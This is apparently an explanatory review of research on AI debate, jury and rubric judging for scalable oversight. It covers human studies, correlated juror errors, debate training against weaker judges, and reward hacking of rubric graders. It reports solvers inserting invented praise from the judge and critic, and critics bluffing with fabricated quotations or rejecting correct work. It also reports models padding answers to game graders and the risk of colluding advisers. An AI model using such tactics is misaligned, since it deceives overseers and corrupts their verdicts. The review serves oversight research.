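In one study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, so someone who always agreed with those answers would have scored 75 per cent. By trying to check the model, the participants did slightly worse, scoring 71 per cent.

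Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate of one turn. They scored 73 per cent and the others 69, and the planned tests found no significant benefit overall. But the people who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong, which are the ones that need a judge. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating.

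More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the AI's answer. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73 per cent right, and those without it got 74 per cent. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

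A capable AI's reputation can influence a judge much as an officer's rank might influence an umpire. Hiding which side the AI prefers would help, and this is fairly easy in a debate because the developers can assign the sides.

All these experiments count a judge as misled only if the verdict is wrong. Holland and colleagues argue that this is too narrow, because a debater who wins honestly can still choose, frame and order true claims to give a false impression of something else. In the necklace debate, for example, the culprit's accuser could prove the case and also accurately mention that another guest was short of money. The judge would convict the right person but leave with an unfounded suspicion of that guest. Their argument is mathematical, and they ran no experiment with people.

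### When more judges help

Adding judges may make up for individual weaknesses, but how much it helps depends on whether the judges make mistakes in the same debates.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for this. If each of K jurors errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two jurors' errors, the share of jurors who err in a debate has the variance

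ε(1 − ε) [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

The average share of jurors who are wrong is ε, regardless of jury size. The majority is wrong only when this share exceeds one half, so if ε is below one half, a smaller variance usually means fewer wrong verdicts. The variance shrinks towards zero as the jury grows if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, the bracket equals K and cancels the division by K, so a hundred jurors are no better than one.

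In this example, each juror is wrong in a quarter of debates, like the invented Judge B. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because in half the debates something in the speeches affects all the jurors alike, so they all vote the same way and are wrong a quarter of the time. In the other half, they err independently.

| Jurors | Variance, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.5 | Wrong verdicts per 100, ρ = 0 | Wrong verdicts per 100, ρ = 0.5 |
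|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.104 | 5 | 15 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.094 | 0 | 12.5 |

Nine independent jurors remove four fifths of the errors. With the correlation between jurors, nine remove only two fifths, and adding more cannot raise that above half.

Real juries can do much worse than they would if their members erred independently. Laddha and colleagues had 16 small language models mark answers as right or wrong with the correct answer in front of them. The best single model was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time. With independent errors, that jury would have been right about 97 per cent of the time. The three models evidently made nearly all their mistakes on the same answers, though a few of these may have been faults in the automatic marking.

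In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of its decisions. This is poor consistency, since a different juror would often have given a different verdict, but voting can correct a juror's mistakes only if the jurors sometimes disagree.

The evidence for human judges is more encouraging. Carro and colleagues regrouped their existing verdicts into small juries. Juries deciding by simple majority were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the juror's confidence, so that one juror at 90 could outvote two at 30 and 40. Weighted juries improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest final accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people. The weighting made little difference, however. Both methods gained 19.4 points (p = 0.028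 for each), and the weighted juries' final accuracy was higher only because they were more accurate before the debate.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Sepinsky expected experts who debate an outcome to pool what they know, but these participants were not experts and had all read the same debate, so they had less to pool. The result still supports having panel members write down their estimates before anyone speaks. When each person instead discussed the debate with two language models that argued opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which is not a clear gain either.

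Discussion sometimes made model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some a true belief and the others a false one. When the panel had to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority switched in 53.8 per cent of cases, and judges in the majority in 5.1 per cent. When consensus was not required, fewer judges switched. But a lone judge with the true belief abandoned the right answer more often (25.8 per cent) than a lone judge with the false belief adopted it (17.7 per cent), even though the judges with the true belief had been more confident.

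Mixed panels did better. Seven judges drawn from five different models, with different invented backgrounds, improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent through discussion, while seven copies of one model got slightly worse. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so either could explain the difference. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any method, as the formula predicts for judges who share their errors.

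These juries heard debates in which nobody was looking for their weak points. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), whose paper Carro and colleagues discuss, argue that diverse juries may reduce the risk from debaters who do. Diversity matters because voting strengthens whichever answer most jurors lean towards. If a debater finds a type of claim on which each juror is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a single juror gives 60 wrong verdicts in 100, while a jury of nine gives about 73, even if the jurors err independently.

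A diverse jury helps against a debater trained to beat it only if the jurors differ on the claims the debater can steer towards. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so their results apply to juries on ordinary questions. To find out how a jury would do against a debater trained to beat it, developers would have to test it on debates made to mislead, as Liu and colleagues did with single judges, and let the honest side answer.

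## AI debates judged by weaker models during training

The debaters in those experiments did not train on the judges' verdicts, so they could not learn from them what would fool the judges. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained a debater on another model's verdicts and tracked how well that judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

### One solution, one critique, eight votes

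The tasks were problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge alone could solve about 67 per cent of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that rate but soon passed it.

The same model solves each problem and criticises the solution. It reasons privately before each task, so the judge sees only the written solution and a short critique. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Averaging the votes reduces random errors, like Judge B's, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

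About half of each training batch trains the model as a solver and the other half trains it as a critic, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers also ran two comparisons. In the first, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the second, a program checked the final answer against the answer key. The second comparison shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect verdicts.

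### Measuring the judge

The solver's reward rises when its solutions improve, but also when it gets better at fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared the verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP (true positives) is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP (false positives) is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The researchers treated a falling score as reward hacking.

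In this invented example, a judge rules on 100 solutions, 70 of them right.

| Invented example | Start of training | Solver has hacked the judge | Critic has hacked the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 | 14 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 21 | 3 | 29 |
| Correct verdicts | 84 | 72 | 43 |
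| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

After the solver hacks the judge, 72% of verdicts are still correct, but only because most of the solutions are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows the damage better, since it falls by two thirds. It falls by about as much when the critic gets the judge to reject almost everything.

The solver's training suffers more when the solver hacks the judge than when the critic does. Once the solver has hacked the judge, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.90, so the solver gains only 0.09 by being right. Once the critic has hacked the judge, the rewards are lower, at 0.20 for a right answer and 0.03 for a wrong one, but the solver gains 0.17 by being right.

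### A small gain that lasted

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on fresh problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent with the judge alone and 77.3 per cent with the answer checker. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer checker's perfect verdicts. The figures come from four runs with debate, three with the judge alone and one with the answer checker. The researchers put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

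Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points. The researchers could find each peak only because they had the answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop training and could continue while the solver got worse.

Slower training may explain part of the difference. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less practice at fooling the judge after the same number of steps. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much this mattered. But slow training alone doesn't easily explain the higher peak, and the solvers also ended up behaving differently.

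Without a critic, the solver learned to include in its solutions remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed the eighth. The solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities, and that the secretary then types the ninth letter first. But the ninth letter may arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, the ninth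 can come at any of k + 1 points in the order or not at all, so the correct total is 704. The solver added comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the paper's name for the critic) and invented praise from the judge, and the real judge accepted 128.

Tricks like these may spread because they work on almost any problem. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well, but the ability to satisfy the judge declined less.

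With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some critiques were short and precise. In one case, the solver needed an equation to have three positive solutions and based its answer on a borderline value. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at that value, and the judge ruled against the solver.

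### Keeping the critic to 150 words

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy also collapsed. They then told the critic to keep to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held.

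The limit restricts good criticism as well as bad. A subtle error in a long solution may take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge who could have followed the full explanation may not be convinced by a short one. Kenton and colleagues consider the limit a stopgap. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

Instructions had little effect when no penalty enforced them. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm right solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Both this critic and one told to attack learned to point out skipped steps and quibble over the wording of the problem. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore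 that instruction and solve the problems. A critic that wrote too much was always penalised because a program can count words, but penalising dishonest criticism would require something that could recognise it.

Other changes to the rules did not help. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, hacking began sooner. Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not learn along with the solver, gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

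Kenton and colleagues don't think the critic has to be honest, because they plan to deploy only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. In their view, a lying critic does no harm as long as the solver improves. However, the same model plays both parts, so the deployed model would also have practised bluffing a judge. The researchers measured whether the model's answers were right, but not whether this practice made it less honest in other ways.

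### What the judge could decide for itself

Under the judge's instructions, the solver wins if its original final answer is right, and the critic wins if that answer is wrong. The judge is also instructed to ignore persuasive language and treat the critique with suspicion, since the critic may look for flaws in a right solution.

The judge has more freedom over what needs proof. The solver may use standard undergraduate facts without proving them, but a solution that relies on an advanced result without a complete proof counts as incorrect. The judge decides which results are advanced ("at your discretion as judge"). The rule is presumably there because, as the instructions warn, the solver might cite results that don't exist.

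These two rules can conflict. A solver that reaches the right answer by citing a genuine but advanced theorem wins under the rule about final answers but loses under the rule about proof. If the judge rejects the solution, the researchers' measure counts this as an error, even though the judge followed its instructions. A critic could also exploit the judge's discretion by calling any theorem advanced. Kenton and colleagues do not report that trick, but one of the critic's main strategies was similar. It pointed to steps the solver really had skipped, which convinced the judge even though a missing step doesn't make the final answer wrong.

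Judging by the final answer also makes the judge's job harder than Irving and colleagues intended. In their example with prime numbers, the judge has to check only one number. Here, a judge who finds an error in the solution may still have to solve the problem, because a flawed solution can reach the right answer.

To test a less capable judge, the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, although many of the replies consisted of capital letters and accusations. Replies made no difference with the normal judge.

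True arguments did not easily persuade the normal judge either. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The model could learn to recognise wrong solutions itself, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

### When the critic condemned everything

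Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on a weaker model's verdicts in mathematics. That solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to harshly condemn solutions whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and denounce it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. Weak model judges can go wrong even when nobody has trained the debaters to beat them, as Carro and colleagues found with Gemma-3-4B.

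The solver could still improve under such a judge. As in the invented example, a judge that rejects most right answers may reject wrong ones even more often, so right answers still get more reward.

Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty as a key difference. They used harder problems and more capable models. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve and judge most of their problems, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, under which the critic gained only from rejections and always spoke last.

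Those rules can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton's critic had the same incentive and also spoke last. The word limit may matter more than either explanation suggests. Kenton's critic could write at most 150 words, while Wells's could write several hundred, and in Kenton's runs without a limit, the critic also ended up hacking the judge. Neither experiment varied the limit and the difficulty separately. The results from Wells and colleagues are also preliminary, because they ran each version of the game only once.

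It is also unclear whether developers need to train the critic. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this sometimes selected wrong answers that the judge rated highly. Adding a critic reduced this problem in coding and formal proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques gave almost no further improvement.

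Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their untrained critics did not help. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. During such a run, the solver can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, as it does with a fixed judge. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 questions in its main analysis.

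### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critic makes a weak judge more accurate, but does not address training. A stronger model answers a coding or logic problem, and a critic then says whether it agrees. Unlike Kenton's critic, this critic is not rewarded for disagreeing. The paper compares this setup with a milder form of consultancy, in which the solver defends its own answer instead of an assigned one.

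The measure is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. For right answers, F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections. If 61 per cent of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 61 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

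A later update, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics:

| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Debate, no rebuttals | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
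| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pair on maths and code, and gpt-oss on maths. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well on maths when it saw only the answer. The solver's speeches had made that judge worse, and the critic only reversed the decline. Rebuttals added little anywhere, so developers who only want a better verdict could stop after the first critique.

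On code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a review of correct verdicts from the successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78 to 100 per cent of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had written.

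The evidence that successful judges checked the critic's claims is mixed. When the critic was wrong, the recall of the larger Qwen pair's judge (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified correctly) fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the fall, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic. Copying the critic works well while the critic is honest and better informed than the judge, but in training, a critic rewarded for rejections would soon exploit a judge that copied it.

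Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. In the successful code and logic pairings, the share of wrong answers accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. This helps training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the solver to repeat it.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, so debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. About half of debate's apparent benefit had come from a prompt that worked poorly for consultancy.

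### Who gets the last word

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the judge always read the critic's speech after the solver's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether going second is an advantage. Each debater had three turns. When debaters alternate, the first can answer two of the opponent's speeches, while the second can answer all three and has the last word. When both write at the same time, each can answer two, and researchers can show the speeches to the judge in either order.

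Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairings held 290 alternating debates. In five pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win between about 128 and 162 of a pairing's debates 95% of the time.

The second speaker may have had another advantage besides the last word. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose views the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own. Models often switched sides to suit this imaginary judge, but the real judge had no instructions to hold those views. The second speaker therefore often got the side the first speaker had originally favoured, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have favoured it too.

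The judge's consistency supports this suspicion, since a judge that largely ignores the debate can be very consistent. Across repeated alternating debates on the same question, it picked the same side 85.9 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs influenced many of its decisions.

Sometimes the first speaker has the advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three models take turns discussing a question and then vote on the answer, with no judge. The strongest model influenced the result more when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

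Developers therefore can't correct for speaking order with one fixed adjustment. They can have two debaters with rival answers write at the same time, but a critic has to read a solution before criticising it. In debates with a critic, having both sides write their closing statements at the same time would partly reduce the effect of speaking order.

### Settling the disagreement before the ruling

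Another proposal is to have the two sides work together until the judge has little left to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two strong models act as advisers. On each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

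Suppose two advisers disagree by a factor of four about how hard it is to set a rod spinning. They discover that one assumed it turns about its centre and the other about its end. The adviser who misread the question can now correct its answer. If neither adviser changes its answer, the judge only needs to check which point the question mentions.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the advisers disagreed and exactly one adviser was right. Weak judges chose the right answer 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with debate, an average gain of 12.9 percentage points. The gain was 21.3 points with one pair of advisers and 4.3 with the other.

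| Method, averaged over both pairs | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Advisers resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always follow the better adviser | 64.6% |

Much of the gain reflects how badly debate did. Judges who read arguments the advisers had written separately were right 57.0 per cent of the time. A developer who knew which adviser was generally better could have used that adviser's answers, without a discussion or a judge, and been right 64.6 per cent of the time.

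The judges also contributed very little. The advisers agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. When both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never caught it. The director of a war game has the same difficulty when an expert panel reports one agreed figure without saying how its members differed. With stronger judges, which could make some use of the arguments, debate did slightly better than the cooperative method.

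Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and they did not train any models with their method. If developers rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, the advisers would get the same reward for agreeing on a wrong answer as for agreeing on the right one. In a debate, a critic gets some reward for objecting. But Kenton and colleagues warn that this protection lasts only while both sides are trying to win, since two colluding models could also fool the judge in a debate.

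## Judging by written rubric

Kenton and colleagues gave their judge written rules but still asked it for one verdict on the whole exchange. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, leaves the judge less discretion. The judge decides only which criteria an answer meets. The score is then calculated from those decisions, as in the formula that Root and Word devised for grading platoons.

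Developers mostly use rubrics to train models on questions that have no answer key, such as requests for medical advice. Nearly all the research therefore concerns single answers, and any conclusions about debate are inferences from it. A debate judge could score both sides against the same rubric and declare the side with the higher score the winner. Each side could also dispute whether the other had met a criterion, which might make the scoring more accurate or might only add another point to argue about.

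### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

R = [Σ<sup>+</sup> w<sub>k</sub>g<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sup>−</sup> |w<sub>k</sub>|(1 − g<sub>k</sub>)] / Σ |w<sub>k</sub>|

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion k, and g<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge decides the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. Σ<sup>+</sup> adds up the criteria with positive weights, which describe what an answer should do, and Σ<sup>−</sup> adds up those with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid. An answer earns a criterion's weight by doing what a positive criterion describes or avoiding what a negative one describes. Dividing by the total weight gives a score between 0 and 1.

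Suppose someone asks why a blood test during pregnancy shows less haemoglobin than before. The weights and answers in this example are invented, but the criteria resemble ones that Mahmoud and colleagues quote.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that plasma increases more than red blood cells | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 | No | Yes |
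| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false medical statement | −3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 12/15 = 0.80 |

The long answer wins despite its false statement because it gains 5 points for the symptoms and the advice and loses only 3 for the falsehood. If the falsehood lost it 6 points, the short answer would win 13 to 12 out of 18 points. The judge's findings are the same in both cases, so the result depends on a weight that someone chose before reading either answer.

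### Criteria and consistency

The main argument for rubrics is that they keep irrelevant things out of the verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 biases that affect model judges, including preferences for length, confident wording and attractive formatting. In one illustration, a plain answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and a wordier one states the opposite "after detailed examination of the decimal values". A judge told to check only which number the answer calls greater has less reason to be impressed by the wording.

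Criteria can also stop a judge from changing its standards. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues gave model judges 650 questions with six answers each. The judges compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers measured inconsistency in two ways. One is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict, so a judge that contradicts itself on 3 of the 15 pairs scores 0.2. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders scores 2, because reversing both verdicts on one pair restores a ranking.

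When all six answers came from the same model, and so were close in quality, even the most consistent judge contradicted itself on 25 per cent of pairs after the order of the two answers was swapped. People's verdicts conflicted on 33 per cent, but different people saw each order, so that figure measures disagreement between people.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were applying different criteria to different pairs, even for the same question, perhaps favouring detail in one pair and brevity in the next. They therefore had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. This reduced the first measure by 16.1 per cent and the second by 11.0 per cent. A judge that had contradicted itself on 40 pairs in 100 would now do so on about 34.

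This is a useful gain in consistency, not accuracy, and most of the inconsistency remained. Across 13 models, the less consistent judges were also less accurate, but making one judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A judge that writes a bad rubric will apply it to all 15 pairs, much as Judge A applies its preference for length.

### Vague criteria and crowded instructions

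Some criteria are much easier to apply than others. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, tested this while building a tool for evaluating chatbots in Singapore's public sector. They had models judge 108 answers and compared the models' verdicts with two people's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When one judge rated eight qualities of style at once, the best kappa was 0.82 for bias but 0.17 for coherence.

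Longer instructions did not solve the problem. Over three rounds, the researchers added stricter definitions, examples and checks. The best average kappa fell by about a fifth for criteria about relevance and hardly changed for style. In a later test, the judge agreed best with people on how specific an answer was when the researchers started from the barest description of specificity.

Tan and colleagues also used a separate judge for some qualities. Kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.56 for empathy and from 0.34 to 0.38 for verbosity. These gains are modest, and part of them may come from using a different model for each quality, although the researchers write in their main text that scoring several qualities at once "substantially degraded" performance.

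Mahmoud and colleagues found an even smaller effect with medical rubrics, whose criteria are mostly concrete. Marking each criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Separate judges are therefore probably worth the extra effort only for vague criteria, and making those criteria concrete may work even better.

### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

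A rubric that works on ordinary answers may stop working once a model trains on it. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

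A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on the training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training began, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and the strong grader on 92.1 per cent.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions it had not trained on. They took the criteria that the grader credited in this test but not in the previous one, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria were worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejected criteria worth 78, the share would be 39 per cent.

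| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak grader counted as progress was false. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to very small models.

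A grader that makes random errors will wrongly credit some new criteria at every test even if the model learns nothing, so the starting rates are not evidence of gaming. Errors also make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvement slows down, which may explain part of the rise without gaming. But the model did get worse. On HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, its score under the weak grader rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 per cent by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 31.9 per cent and ended at 31.6.

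This was hard to predict from the graders' error rates before training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader gave about twice as many false credits as the strong one in medicine and almost four times as many in science. Over the training runs, it gave about seven times as many. The standards differ slightly, because the first count relies on a majority of the panel and the second on all three members. Still, the larger gap during training fits the UK AISI researchers' warning that training steers answers towards a judge's mistakes.

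The figures for the strong grader are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts, the strong grader did about as well as the panel members. Some of its supposedly false credits may therefore have been correct. The researchers also ran each combination of grader and subject only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### Three ways to get undeserved credit

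The runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake and a smaller model sort the explanations into types. This table illustrates the types with invented criteria and answers.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | Mentions tiredness and pale skin |
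| The grader supplies something the answer leaves out | 34.6% | Recommends iron tablets and explains why | Recommends iron tablets |
| The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | States that plasma increases more than red blood cells | Says that blood changes during pregnancy |

The shares hardly changed during training and were almost the same for both graders and both subjects. The model just produced more answers of the kinds that the graders already misjudged.

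The graders' instructions already clearly told them to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, except where the criterion merely listed examples. They still failed to apply this rule. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, most of these failures are errors rather than biases, because the grader misjudges what the answer contains instead of preferring some irrelevant feature.

An opponent in a debate might catch many of these mistakes. The opponent can easily point out that an answer lists two symptoms instead of three, and the judge can check by counting. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges sometimes ignore correct objections, and nobody has yet shown that debate reduces this kind of false credit.

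### Higher scores for worse answers

Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something important out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained under the strong grader with those of the original model on 500 questions. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

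The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only in completeness, which the rubrics mainly rewarded. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a certain style, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or other faults made up 8.6 per cent. During training, the model's score on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

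This imbalance arises because a doctor can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might add. A model without access to the list scores best by mentioning as many facts as it can, which is how the long answer about haemoglobin won. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers to the same question met more of the criteria about inclusion, they also tended to contain more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false did not rise.

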